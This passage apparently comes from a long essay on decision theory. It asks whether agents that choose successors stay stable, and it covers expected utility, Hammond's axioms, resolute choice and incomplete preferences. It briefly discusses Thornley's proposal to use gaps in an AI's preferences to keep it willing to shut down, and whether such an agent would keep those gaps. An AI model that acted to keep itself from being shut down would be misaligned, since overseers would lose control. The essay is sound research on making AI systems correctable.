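The first assumption is consequentialist choice. The agent faces an ordered list of lotteries, one for each action it could take, and its behaviour depends only on that list, not on what happened earlier, how the options arose or who is offering them. An action's position on the list is its only label. Every list has the same length, at least two, and every lottery is over the same finite set of outcomes.

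On its own, this excludes very little. An agent that always takes the first action satisfies it, as does one that picks at random or one that wants an expected value as close as possible to 12. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* uses a stricter version, in which only the probabilities of the consequences may affect how a player ranks two strategies. That version would exclude agents that respond to an option's position on the list, which the theorem needs its second assumption to exclude.

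The second assumption concerns the retiring leader, who must appoint a successor before knowing which of at least two situations the successor will face. The probabilities of the situations don't depend on whom the leader appoints. Each candidate would lead to some lottery in each situation, and averaging these lotteries, weighted by the probabilities of the situations, gives one overall lottery per candidate. The leader sees only the list of overall lotteries, so appointing a successor is another choice from a list of lotteries.

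Call a candidate a match if it would lead to the same lottery as the leader in every situation. The post reaches its definition of stability through four versions:

1. The leader always picks a successor that would choose each action with the same probability as the leader, in every situation.
2. The leader does so whenever the list holds such a candidate.
3. The leader picks a match whenever the list holds one.
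4. Whenever the list holds a match, the leader's choice leads to the same overall lottery as picking the match.

The second version, which was the model for the general form, allows for lists with no suitable candidate. It is still too strict, because two different actions may have the same consequences, so the third version compares consequences instead of actions. The post then moves to a fourth version to handle lists with several acceptable candidates. The fourth is weaker than the third, which makes the theorem stronger because more agents satisfy its assumption.

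The last step is essential because the post allows situations with probability zero. Suppose the first situation is certain and the second has probability zero, and a rival would copy the leader in the first but not in the second. The rival and the match then have the same overall lottery. The leader sees two identical entries and can't tell which is the match, so it responds the same way in either order. In at least one order, it may pick the rival. No consequentialist agent can therefore pass the third version, but under the fourth, choosing either candidate is acceptable.

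None of the four versions asks whether the successor thinks like the leader, as the definition by Yudkowsky does.

### Some leaders that fail and one that passes

Take a leader that always picks the option with an expected payoff closest to £12. Two situations are equally likely. The first offers £10 or £8, and the second offers £10 or £14.50. The leader would take £10 in both, because £10 is £2 away from £12 and £14.50 is £2.50 away. It now has to choose between two candidates:

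| Candidate | First situation | Second situation | Average | Distance from £12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | £10 | £10 | £10 | £2 |
| Rival | £10 | £14.50 | £12.25 | £0.25 |

The leader's own rule leads it to appoint the rival, because £14.50 is too high on its own but almost right when averaged with £10. The leader isn't stable, since it has chosen a successor that will do something the leader would have refused to do.

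A leader that maximises expected money would take £10 in the first situation and £14.50 in the second, so its copy averages £12.25. No rival can get more in either situation, so no rival can average more than the copy, even if the situations aren't equally likely.

An agent that always takes the first option also fails, simply because its choices depend on the order of the list. With the options listed as above, it would take £10 both times, but if the list of candidates starts with the rival that takes £14.50 in the second situation, the agent appoints that rival. An agent that picks at random fails too, because it picks the rival half the time, and the resulting mixture differs from the lottery that its copy would have produced.

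### What the leader cannot see

The first step of the proof shows that some patterns of choice can't survive whatever the reasons behind them. Suppose a leader takes tea from the list "tea, coffee" and coffee from the list "coffee, tea". Consider two setups, each with two equally likely situations:

| Setup | Situations | First candidate takes | Second candidate takes | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
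| 1 | "tea, coffee" or "coffee, tea" | Tea in one, coffee in the other | Tea in both | First |
| 2 | "tea, coffee" or "tea, tea" | Coffee in one, tea in the other | Tea in both | Second |

In both setups, the first candidate brings an even chance of tea or coffee, and the second brings tea for certain. The leader sees the same list each time, so it must respond in the same way. But to be stable it has to end up with the even chance in setup 1 and with certain tea in setup 2, which no consequentialist agent can do.

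To state this generally, we write each lottery as a row of probabilities, one per outcome, so that lotteries can be added and subtracted. Suppose the leader's choice leads to *L*₁ in situation 1 and *L*₂ in situation 2. Let *m* be a shift of probability between outcomes, and suppose that *L*₁ + *m* is also achievable in situation 1, and *L*₂ − *m* in situation 2.

- In setup 1, the situations are 1 and 2. The match comes first, with (*L*₁ + *L*₂)/2. A rival that leads to *L*₁ and *L*₂ − *m* comes second, with (*L*₁ + *L*₂ − *m*)/2.
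- In setup 2, we replace situation 2 with one where every action leads to *L*₂ − *m*. A rival that leads to *L*₁ + *m* in situation 1 comes first, with (*L*₁ + *L*₂)/2. The match comes second, with (*L*₁ + *L*₂ − *m*)/2.

The lists are identical, but the leader needs the first lottery in one setup and the second lottery in the other. That is possible only if *m* is zero. If the lists have more than two places, we can fill the rest with candidates whose overall lotteries are the same in both setups.

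A shift *m* is a rejected move if the leader could have made it and didn't. The result is that a stable leader never rejects both a move and its reverse, whether in the same situation or in two different ones. So a stable leader never tosses a coin between tea and coffee, because doing so would reject both the move to certain tea and the move to certain coffee, which are opposites.

The coin toss raises the only unresolved point in the proof. The post lets situations 1 and 2 be the same situation, but then the rival in setup 1 has to act differently on two identical lists, which a consequentialist can't do. The post permits such rivals, but a reader who wants to exclude them can replace the second situation in both setups. Let the coin toss lead to *L*, with *L* + *m* and *L* − *m* both achievable. In setup 1, let every action in the second situation lead to *L*, and in setup 2 let every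 action there lead to *L* − *m*. The two lists again agree, with *L* in first place and *L* − *m*/2 in second, and the match is first in one setup and second in the other.

### From rejected moves to utilities

The second step shows that rejected moves fill in the gaps between them. Suppose the leader rejects *m*₁ in situation 1 and *m*₂ in situation 2. Give the situations probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, and offer the leader a match and a rival that makes both moves. The rival's overall lottery differs from the match's by

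*p* *m*₁ + (1 − *p*) *m*₂.

A stable leader ends up with the match's lottery, so it has also rejected this average move. The average can't be zero, because *m*₁ and *m*₂ would then point in opposite directions, which the first step ruled out. In the example, the money maximiser rejects moving from £10 to £8 in one situation and from £14.50 to £10 in the other. If the situations are equally likely, the average move shifts half the probability from £14.50 to £8, which the maximiser also rejects when it turns down the rival.

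This step works only because the leader uses one rule for everything, so a move it rejects when appointing a successor goes into the same collection as the moves it rejects when acting.

So the rejected moves form a convex set, meaning that any average of two members is a member. Their reverses form another convex set that doesn't overlap the first. The hyperplane separation theorem, a standard result in geometry, guarantees a flat boundary between them. With three outcomes, the lotteries form a triangle with a guaranteed outcome at each corner, and the boundary is a straight line. With four outcomes, they form a tetrahedron and the boundary is a plane. The leader could always have made a smaller version of any move by mixing, so both sets contain moves as short as we like, and the boundary has to pass through the point that represents no move.

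Now draw an arrow *u* at right angles to the boundary, pointing away from the rejected moves. None of the rejected moves goes forwards along the arrow, so in every situation the leader's choice is already as far forwards as it could be. If a lottery gives outcome *i* the probability *pᵢ*, its position along the arrow is

*p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … + *pₙuₙ*.

That is an expected utility, with the components of the arrow as the utilities. The leader acts as if it had a utility function, although the setup does not include one.

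For an agent that maximises expected money when the possible outcomes are £8, £10 and £14.50, the arrow is about (−2.83, −0.83, 3.67). Each number is one of the amounts minus their average, £10.83, and this subtraction doesn't change the agent's choices. Doubling all three numbers would make the arrow longer without changing its direction. The post concludes that an agent really has a single direction, and that the freedom to change the zero and the unit of a utility function comes only from writing that direction as numbers.

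There is also only one such direction. Suppose two different arrows of equal length both fitted the leader's choices, and the leader, starting from a lottery that gives every outcome some chance, could take a small step along the first arrow or an equal step along the second. It would have to choose the step along each arrow, which is impossible because a consequentialist agent produces a single result from a given list.

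### Ties, and why a constant utility function doesn't help

Some moves lie exactly along the boundary. A gamble with a 9/13 chance of £8 and a 4/13 chance of £14.50 has an expected value of £10, so the money maximiser's arrow doesn't determine the choice between the gamble and a certain £10. The agent still has to choose, and by the first step of the proof it must make the same choice every time. If it once takes the £10 over the gamble, it can never do the reverse.

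The proof handles ties by repeating the argument for the moves along the boundary. These also form a convex set that doesn't overlap with its reverse, so a second arrow, at right angles to the first, breaks the first arrow's ties. With three outcomes, this leaves no ties between different lotteries. Among options with equal expected money, the agent either always takes the one with the greater chance of £10 or always the one with the smaller chance. With *n* outcomes there are *n* − 1 arrows, and after the last one only identical lotteries remain tied.

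An "expected utility maximiser" in the theorem is therefore an agent with a ranked series of utility functions, using each later one only to break ties left by those before it. Every such agent is a maximiser in the ordinary sense, since it always picks an option with the highest expected value of its first utility function. But many ordinary maximisers don't qualify. An agent that values tea and coffee equally and takes whichever is listed first maximises expected utility but fails in one of the two setups with tea and coffee. The post's title is accurate only for maximisers that break every tie in a fixed way.

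This also rules out the constant utility function, under which any behaviour counts as maximising. In the geometry, a constant function corresponds to an arrow of length zero, which has no direction and so can't mark a boundary. The more basic reason is that the second assumption concerns what the agent does. Describing the agent that takes the first option as indifferent to everything doesn't change the fact that it will hand over to a rival that behaves differently.

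### The converse

So far the proof has shown only that a stable consequentialist must be a maximiser of this kind. If these maximisers were not stable either, no consequentialist would be stable, and the theorem would be vacuously true.

Let *U* be the leader's first utility function. In situation *i*, which has probability *pᵢ*, let the match lead to *Lᵢ* and some other candidate to *Kᵢ*. The match does what the leader would do, so *U*(*Lᵢ*) is at least as high as *U*(*Kᵢ*) in every situation. Expected utilities average in the same way as lotteries do, which gives

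Σ *pᵢU*(*Lᵢ*) ≥ Σ *pᵢU*(*Kᵢ*).

If the match does strictly better in at least one situation that could arise, it wins. Otherwise the two candidates tie in every such situation, and the same comparison applies to the second utility function, then to the third. If they tie on all of them, their lotteries are identical and it makes no difference which one the leader picks. Choosing at random among several candidates can't help either, because the result is the same as appointing one candidate that randomises in the same proportions.

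The averaging step fails for the leader that aims for £12, because the candidate closest to £12 in each situation may not be the one whose average is closest to £12. A candidate that has the most money in each situation does have the most on average. Arbital argues informally that a paperclip maximiser wouldn't build an agent with different goals. The proof makes this argument exact for agents that know what each candidate would do.

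The argument needs only two situations and two candidates. An agent that is stable in every setup of that size must be an expected utility maximiser, and the converse then implies that it is stable with any number of situations.

### What each assumption contributes

Dropping the second assumption would allow every agent that responds only to the list, including the one that picks at random. Dropping the first would allow the program that chooses an exact copy of itself whenever one is available, even if it aims for £12 in its ordinary business. That program isn't a consequentialist, because its choice depends on who the candidates are.

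The theorem is strong because it combines two conditions. The leader is meant to appoint the match, but it sees only a list of lotteries without the candidates' names. It can reliably end up with the match's lottery only if its ordinary rule would have picked that lottery anyway. A maximiser also rejects rivals for the right reason, which is that their lotteries are worse. If two candidates swapped their behaviour, their lotteries would swap places on the list, and the maximiser would still pick the better one.

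The post presents the theorem as an argument for expected utility maximisation that is "arguably stronger" than the usual ones. This seems doubtful as a claim about how agents ought to choose. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem establishes the familiar claim that non-maximisers are liable to follow strategies that some other strategy beats. That objection doesn't apply to this result, which doesn't mention beaten strategies. But for the same reason, the result gives a non-maximiser no grounds for regret. The leader that aims for £12 appoints a rival that comes within 25 pence of that target, so it has done well by its own standard. The theorem shows that the leader's way of choosing won't last through every handover.

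### Hammond's argument from decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond had derived a similar result in 1988, with no successors in it. Hammond (1992) reviews the argument in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*. It concerns decision trees, which are branching diagrams where some forks are choices, others are chance events with known probabilities, and each branch ends in a consequence. A decision rule marks one or more options as acceptable at every choice. Hammond starts with three axioms:

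- The rule covers every possible finite tree.
- At any point in a tree, the rule recommends what it would recommend if the part still ahead were the whole problem.
- If the same lotteries are achievable in two trees, acceptable choices lead to the same lotteries in both, however differently the trees branch.

The leader that aims for £12 breaks these axioms with the same numbers as before. Suppose a coin toss gives it £10 on heads, and on tails a choice between £10 and £14.50. Once the coin has landed on tails, only that choice remains, so by the second axiom the leader takes £10. It therefore gets £10 however the coin lands. Now suppose it has to commit before the toss to either a certain £10 or an even chance of £10 or £14.50. It takes the even chance, because that averages £12.25. The same lotteries were achievable in both trees, but the leader ended up with different ones, contrary to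 the third axiom. Appointing a successor before knowing the situation is much like committing before the toss.

The general principle is independence. For any lotteries *X*, *Y* and *Z*, and any probability *p* above zero, an agent must weakly prefer *X* to *Y* if and only if it weakly prefers "*X* with probability *p*, otherwise *Z*" to "*Y* with probability *p*, otherwise *Z*". Independence is usually an axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but Hammond derives it, along with a complete and transitive ranking of all lotteries.

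*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) illustrates this kind of mistake with a story from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to have a radio installed, which would bring the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems trifling to him. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not spend $93.85 on a radio for it. Buying the radio with the car or afterwards leaves him with the same car, radio and bank balance, so if he cares only about those things, he should make the same choice in both cases.

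Hammond's three axioms don't quite yield expected utility, because they also allow an agent that first maximises the chance of its favourite outcome and considers the other outcomes only to break ties. Hammond excludes this agent by adding a continuity axiom: if an option remains acceptable as the probabilities approach a limit, it must also be acceptable at the limit.

The leaders in the newer theorem violate that axiom whenever there are three or more outcomes, if we count as acceptable only what they actually pick. For example, a money maximiser that breaks ties in favour of a guaranteed £10 picks a gamble between £8 and £14.50 when the chance of £14.50 is even slightly above 4/13, but picks the £10 when the chance is exactly 4/13. If it broke ties in favour of the gamble, it would pick the £10 whenever the chance was even slightly below 4/13, but pick the gamble at exactly 4/13.

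The two results differ here because of how they treat ties. Under Hammond's rule, two options can be equally acceptable, with no need to choose between them. The leader's successor has to produce the same lottery as the leader, so it matters which of the tied options the leader would actually have taken, and a coin toss or a position on the list isn't a stable way of deciding.

The two theorems also treat impossible situations differently. Hammond removes every zero-probability branch, because otherwise the theory would trivially imply that no consequence is regrettable. A choice that will never arise can't affect any lottery, so every option in it would be acceptable, and the second axiom would then make those options acceptable in real choices too. Hammond returns to the problem in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, which allows other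 kinds of probability in the trees, including infinitely small ones, and derives a ranked series of utilities. The theorem about successors can include impossible situations because its final definition of stability ignores what candidates would do in them.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem requires stability in every possible setup, but a non-maximiser may go a long time without meeting a setup in which it is unstable. If no option that ever comes up is worth more than £12, the option closest to £12 is always the one worth most. In that range, the leader that aims for £12 behaves like a maximiser and keeps appointing its copy. The theorem implies that in some setup it would hand over to something different, but doesn't establish how common such setups are. Some of those in the proof are odd, such as those where every action leads to the same lottery.

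Outcomes also have to be things that any action could lead to. Suppose someone walks to work because they like walking, and we record this by distinguishing the outcome "arrived on foot" from "arrived by bus". The proof may then require a situation in which taking the bus leads to arriving on foot, which is impossible. If we leave the walk out of the outcomes, every situation the proof may require is possible again, but the person's choices no longer depend only on the outcomes, so the person isn't a consequentialist in the theorem's sense.

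*Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* raises the same difficulty for money pumps and similar arguments. If outcomes have to include everything an agent cares about, many of the lotteries and sequences of choices that the arguments need may be impossible. The post suggests testing each general decision rule on an agent that cares only about money, which avoids this problem. A rule that serves this agent badly is probably not the right rule for anyone. That could support a claim about rationality, which is the post's aim. It is less useful for predicting successors, because instability in one agent with simple tastes doesn't show that an agent with complicated tastes is unstable.

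In the 1992 paper, Hammond would instead include anything of ethical relevance in the consequences. He admits that consequentialism then becomes a tautology, and that it has content only once somebody has specified which consequences count. For the theorem about successors, each thing added to the outcomes makes some of the required setups harder to realise.

The theorem also requires a finite number of outcomes, because its proof uses a version of the separation theorem that works only in finitely many dimensions. The post acknowledges that the result therefore can't handle infinite ethics, the study of how to compare worlds that contain infinite amounts of value. The restriction is mild for most practical purposes. For example, an agent that cares about money can usually round to the nearest penny, which leaves finitely many outcomes because the total amount of money is limited.

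A bigger assumption is that the leader knows the lotteries. A director who appoints a successor has to guess what each candidate would do and how likely each situation is. A perfect maximiser with bad estimates may pass over its own copy for a rival that it wrongly expects to do better. The theorem excludes this case because the leader's list is correct by definition. Hammond's 2022 paper relaxes part of the assumption. It includes events without given probabilities and shows that, under some further conditions, the agent must act as if it had assigned probabilities to them. Hammond leaves events that the agent failed to foresee for later work.

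Few agents choose successors, and the post concedes that people do so no more often than they meet money pumps. Its author hopes that something like the theorem also applies to thinking, but leaves this to further work. A person chooses a plan, learns something, and then acts on both, so choosing the plan is a little like choosing a successor. The post lists several reasons for doubt. People may care about the thoughts themselves, they don't survey every possible thought before having one, and thinking improves their predictions, so the probabilities aren't independent of which thought they choose.

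The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that one rule governs both ordinary decisions and handovers. A director might set prices to bring expected profit as close as possible to a target, but fill vacancies by asking each candidate what prices they would set and appointing someone who gives the same answers as the director. This director appoints a match whenever there is one, in every setup, without being a maximiser. The theorem excludes the director only because the interviews provide information that isn't in the lotteries. Before applying the theorem to a firm or a program, we would have to find out whether it chooses successors by the same procedure it uses for its other choices.

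## Whether any other kind of agent passes

The theorem in *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* covers only agents whose choices depend solely on the lotteries on offer. If every other kind of agent fails too, a definition of stability must either rule nothing out or admit only expected utility maximisers. But economists, philosophers and AI researchers have defended several kinds of agent that violate the axioms of utility theory and still seem to have no reason to replace themselves.

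### A mother with one treat

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, describes a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either outright. Once the coin has landed, she gives the treat to the winner.

No utility function over "the girl gets it" and "the boy gets it" fits her preferences. If each is worth 1, a coin toss is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, so it can't be better than both. She also violates the independence axiom, which says that someone who is indifferent between the two outcomes shouldn't care if we swap one for the other in half the cases. She cares a good deal.

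Suppose the girl wins, and the boy asks for another toss, pointing out that their mother still prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat. The mother's options are the same as before, so if she chose only by the lotteries on offer, she would have to agree. The same would be true after every later toss, so neither child would ever get the treat.

Machina answers that the boy has had his chance, and that this still counts. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* explains that, on this view, a risk an agent has already run is gone in the sense that the agent has "borne" it, but it is still relevant. The agent continues to judge whole plans, including the branches that can no longer happen.

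To see how this works, let *p* be the girl's overall chance of getting the treat, and let the mother score a plan by 4*p*(1 − *p*). A fair toss scores 1 and an outright gift scores 0. After the girl has won, the mother compares:

| What she does now | Girl's overall chance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the girl the treat | 1/2 | 1 |
| Tosses again | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| Gives it to the boy | 0 | 0 |

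So she abides by the toss, using the same ranking that made her want a toss in the first place.

### What such an agent gains

Lotito retells an example by Howard Raiffa that involves larger sums. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and you will draw one at nine o'clock. An orange ball pays nothing. A white ball lets you choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Offered only that choice, you would take the certain million, but you prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. (Most people give a similar pattern of answers in a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais.) At 8:55 you plan to gamble if you draw a white ball, because that plan gives you a 10% chance of $5 million, but if you are holding a white ball at 9:05, you want the certain million instead.

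An agent that treats the choice at 9:05 as a new one isn't stable, because at 8:55 it would rather leave the decision to someone who will gamble. A "sophisticated" agent foresees its change of mind and plans to take the million from the start, which gives it an 11% chance of a million, though it would prefer the gamble. At 9:05, Machina's agent still takes into account the 89% chance of nothing that it has just escaped, so it gambles as planned and has no reason to leave the decision to anyone else.

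Lotito shows that anyone with these preferences has to give something up. Agents who treat the later choice as new fail to carry out their plans. Sophisticated agents carry out their plans but choose differently than they would if offered the same overall probabilities in a single step. Machina's agent avoids both faults by letting branches that can no longer happen affect its choice, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

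The philosopher Edward McClennen reached a similar position, which he called resolute choice. A resolute agent picks the plan that looks best at the outset and sticks to it, even when that means doing something the agent no longer wants to do. McClennen defends this on the practical ground that a resolute agent does better by its original standard than a sophisticated one. Lotito illustrates this with Hammond's example of a potential addict, who would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop, but will want to carry on after starting. The sophisticated person never starts, while the resolute person starts and then stops.

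Lotito treats the two models as substantially equivalent, but they can differ when the agent chooses a successor. The mother takes the first toss into account and wants to give the girl the treat. The resolute drug-taker wants to carry on and stops only because of the resolution. If the drug-taker could appoint a successor at that moment, their present wishes would favour one who carries on. A resolute agent therefore passes only if its resolution also covers appointing a successor.

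### How much history to allow

If history may matter in any way at all, every agent passes, because, as Lotito points out, any sequence of choices carries out some plan. The agent that switches at noon can appeal to the plan "paperclips until noon, then staples", and a mother who keeps tossing until the boy wins can appeal to "toss until the boy wins". A plan can be tailor-made to fit any behavior, just as a utility function can.

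Machina's formula suggests a limit. Let *V* be the agent's ranking of whole lotteries at the outset. Let *h* list the branches that chance has since closed off, with their outcomes and probabilities, and let *Z* be what the agent might do with the probability that remains. The agent then ranks its options by

*V*ₕ(*Z*) = *V*(*h*, *Z*).

History can affect the choice only through *h*, and *V* stays fixed. Two agents with the same *V* that have borne the same risks must choose alike, whatever else happened to them. If an agent has borne no risk, *h* is empty and it must choose as if it had no past.

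That is enough to fail the agent that switches at noon, provided someone states *V* and the outcomes beforehand. No chance event takes place in the morning, so the agent can't use its history to justify the switch. If *V* ranks lotteries by paperclips, a staple maker is as bad a successor at noon as at eleven. The mother who tosses a coin until the boy wins also fails, because her plan gives the girl no chance and scores 0.

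Within this limit, some agents that failed the theorem's test become stable. The leader that aimed for £12 would have taken £10 in both situations, but appointed a rival that would take £14.50 in the second. Suppose the leader instead takes into account the risk it has borne. In the second situation, it remembers that it might have been in the first, with £10, so it takes £14.50 to bring the overall average closer to £12. The rival now does exactly what the leader would have done, so appointing it is not a betrayal. The drawback is that predicting this leader's choice requires knowing what else might have happened, as well as the options in front of it.

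A successor needs the same information. If the mother leaves the room after the toss and a babysitter with identical preferences takes over, the babysitter will toss again unless someone mentions the first toss. To count as being like the mother, a successor must therefore share her knowledge of the risks already run as well as her preferences.

With that settled, the mother does well on all three constraints. We could also treat "the girl gets the treat after a fair toss" and "the girl gets it outright" as separate outcomes worth 1 and 0. The mother is then an expected utility maximiser who cares about fairness. She still appoints a successor who abides by the toss, so the verdict doesn't change. The theorem doesn't apply to her under this description either, because it would need a situation in which giving the girl the treat outright leads to the outcome "the girl gets the treat after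 a fair toss".

The mother also passes if the coin slightly favours the girl, because abiding by the result still scores more than tossing again. Tossing again scores more only when the girl's chance on each toss exceeds about 62%, and with a coin that biased, the mother would do better to announce beforehand that the girl has to win twice. She also rejects a successor who would give in to the boy, because what that successor would do lowers the score from 1 to 0.75.

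### Gaps in an agent's preferences

Agents with incomplete preferences face a different threat, which is that they might do better by filling in the gaps. Take three jobs:

- *A*: accountant
- *A*+: accountant, with a slightly higher salary
- *B*: musician

In the single-sweetening money pump, an agent starts with *A*. It prefers *A*+ to *A* but has no preference between *B* and either of them. Someone offers to swap *A* for *B*, and will then offer to swap *B* for *A*+. If the agent swaps only for something it prefers, it turns down *B* and keeps *A*. It loses nothing it had, but it misses the chance to get *A*+.

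John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent in this position would commit itself to complete preferences. In their example, the agent is the two of them sharing a pizza, where either can veto a change of topping. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings.

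Suppose that on 50 evenings John and David have a mushroom pizza and someone offers to swap it for anchovy, and on another 50 they have anchovy and someone offers to swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes every swap to anchovy and David vetoes every swap to pepperoni, so they eat 50 mushroom pizzas and 50 anchovy. If both give up their vetoes, they eat 50 anchovy and 50 pepperoni. They eat as much anchovy as before, but they now have pepperoni instead of mushroom, and both of them like pepperoni better.

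The bargain needs adjusting when the offers are uneven. If mushroom is offered on 20 evenings and anchovy on 80, giving up both vetoes would leave David with far less anchovy. But David can agree to allow the pepperoni swap with probability one quarter. On average, they then eat 80 anchovy pizzas and 20 pepperoni, instead of 80 anchovy and 20 mushroom.

Wentworth and Lorell think this generalises. Whenever an agent prefers option A to option B but has no preference between either of them and a third option, C, it can add the missing preferences, at random if necessary, in a way that shifts probability from B to A. If no such trio exists, a utility function already fits the agent's preferences. So on their account, only utility maximisers would leave their own preferences unchanged. Wentworth had argued four years earlier that missing preferences do no harm, and he credits Nate Soares, another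 AI safety researcher, with the objection that changed his mind.

### Thornley's reply

Thornley, who wants to use gaps to keep AI systems willing to shut down, replies that the argument depends on short-sighted trading. The two friends look ahead when they draw up their contract, but they judge each swap only by whether the new pizza is better than the one they have. Wentworth and Lorell had noticed this too, and suggest that it fits cases where the foresight comes from a designer, evolution or a training process rather than from the trader.

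An agent that looks ahead for itself doesn't need the contract. Thornley proposes that it rule out any sequence of trades if another available sequence ends in something it prefers, and then choose freely among the rest. In the jobs example, this rules out keeping *A*, because the agent could get *A*+. The agent accepts *B*, and then either keeps it or trades it for *A*+. It still has no preference between *B* and *A*+.

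Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which trades are coming. Thornley answers that knowing the probabilities is enough. Suppose *A* scores 0 for love of the work and 10 for money, *A*+ scores 0 and 11, and *B* scores 10 and 0. The agent gives love a weight somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6 and money the rest, and it prefers one option to another only if that option has the higher weighted total at every weight in the range. If accepting *B* leads to *A*+ with a probability of 10% and otherwise to *B*, accepting it scores an average of 9 for love and 1.1 for money. With a weight of 0.4 on love, the total is 4.26, against 6 for *A*. With a weight of 0.6, the total is 5.84, against 4 for *A*. The agent therefore has no preference between accepting *B* and keeping *A*, so keeping *A* is not a mistake.

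This didn't satisfy one reader, who thought that an agent left with *A* when *A*+ had turned out to be available would still feel cheated. The complaint suggests a principle: prefer one lottery to another if, however chance falls, you never disprefer its outcome and sometimes prefer it. Thornley shows that for an agent with gaps this principle leads in a circle. Let *A*− and *B*− be slightly worse versions of the two jobs and *B*+ a slightly better one, and toss a coin:

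- *B* beats "*B*− on heads, *A*+ on tails"
- "*B*− on heads, *A*+ on tails" beats *A*
- *A* beats "*A*− on heads, *B*+ on tails"
- "*A*− on heads, *B*+ on tails" beats *B*

In each comparison the winner is better on one side of the coin, and the agent has no preference on the other.

Even a far-sighted designer doesn't always gain by filling the gaps in a short-sighted agent's preferences. Suppose the agent takes *A* over *B* with probability *p*. Half the time, choosing *B* leads to *A*+, and the other half, choosing *A* leads to *B*+. The agent misses an improvement with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 whatever *p* is. If the first case happens 60% of the time instead, the designer can cut the chance of a miss to 40% by making the agent always choose *B*. Teaching the agent to look ahead would cut it to zero.

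### Petersen's theorems

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns this reply into theorems. Under Petersen's rule, the agent picks any plan that is acceptable now and was not strictly worse, at an earlier point, than another plan that is acceptable now. The agent uses the past only to break ties, so the rule never makes it choose against its preferences. If its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, an agent that follows this rule never carries out a plan that is strictly worse than another available one.

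The result holds for more than one way of planning. If the agent predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them, the theorem covers chance events of any kind. If it makes a new plan at each step, the theorem holds only if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards.

Avoiding losses would mean little if the rule gradually made the agent behave as though its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls trammelling. A mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water might set off towards the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but it was free to pick either, and Petersen argues that a gap in preferences consists in this freedom. Petersen makes this conceptual argument for the case where the agent knows all the choices and chances that lie ahead.

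The theorems about trammelling concern agents that come upon choices they hadn't thought of. Such choices can reduce an agent's freedom only if they involve new options. Suppose the agent turns down *A*+ for *B*, and then someone unexpectedly offers it *A* for *B*. It has no preference between *A* and *B*, but it has to refuse, because it could have had *A*+. In practice it now acts as if it preferred *B* to *A*, though it is still free to choose between *A*+ and *B*. Petersen proves that such losses are limited when the options fall into classes, with every option comparable to all those in its own class and to no others. However many choices the agent meets, it stays free to choose among a set of options that includes at least one from each class.

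Wentworth replied that this describes trammelling that happens all at once, because the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts like any agent with complete preferences. Petersen answered that the agent may take *B* from a set today and *A*+ from the same set tomorrow, which no strict preference allows. Their positions moved closer when Wentworth asked instead whether the agent would ever spend resources to move from one side of the gap to the other. Petersen thought the theorems gave grounds for optimism, but hadn't yet worked out how an agent that met the rest of Thornley's requirements would behave.

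### Would the agent keep its gaps?

None of this shows that an agent with gaps in its preferences would choose a successor with gaps. One reader of this debate objected that anyone who can build a capable agent with incomplete preferences can build a similar one with complete preferences, often more simply. This doesn't refute Petersen, whose theorems imply that gaps are harmless, not that they are unavoidable. But whether the agent with gaps is stable depends partly on whether it would choose the complete agent as its successor.

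Thornley concedes that an agent might close its preferential gaps. The reason Gandhi refused the pill also gives an agent a reason not to reverse its preferences, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to keep a gap. If the agent has a gap between *A* and *B*, a successor that always takes *B* over *A* never does anything the present agent objects to.

The weights for love and money show how little it would take. Suppose the agent settles each choice between *A* and *B* by tossing a coin, and compares a copy of itself with three other successors:

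| Successor | Score with love at 0.4 | Score with love at 0.6 | Compared with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, which tosses a coin each time | 5 | 5 | |
| Always takes *B* | 4 | 6 | Gap |
| Tosses one coin today and always prefers the winner | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| The same, with 0.1 more money | 5.06 | 5.04 | Better |

The agent has a gap between the copy and a successor that always takes *B*, so a small payment won't settle that choice. But it is exactly indifferent between the copy and a successor that fills the gap by a single toss, because both give the same chances of *A* and *B*. A tiny payment is therefore enough to make it choose that successor. In Yudkowsky's terms, this agent is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable with respect to its gaps, much like the satisficer.

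Describing the agent as a committee doesn't change whether it passes. Petersen argues that a single agent with a gap in its preferences is different from two subagents with vetoes, and another reader replied that a single agent could notice the same opportunities for trade among its own standards. If both descriptions specify the same trading rule, the agent makes the same swaps under each. The disagreement comes from the trading rule, which is short-sighted in Wentworth and Lorell's version but not in Petersen's.

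Thornley has considered two remedies. One is Tim L. Williamson's argument that filling a gap will often lead to choices between other options that look bad from the agent's present point of view. Thornley had seen only a short version of the argument and wasn't convinced. The other remedy, which Thornley wouldn't want to rely on, is to train the agent to value its present pattern of preferences for its own sake. Such an agent would turn down the single-toss successor unless the payment outweighed that wish, so it would have a measurable margin.

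### Planning before the evidence

An updateless agent follows the plan it would have chosen before observing anything. In the counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. The coin lands heads, and the predictor asks you for £100. If it had landed tails, the predictor would have given you £10,000, but only if you would have paid on heads.

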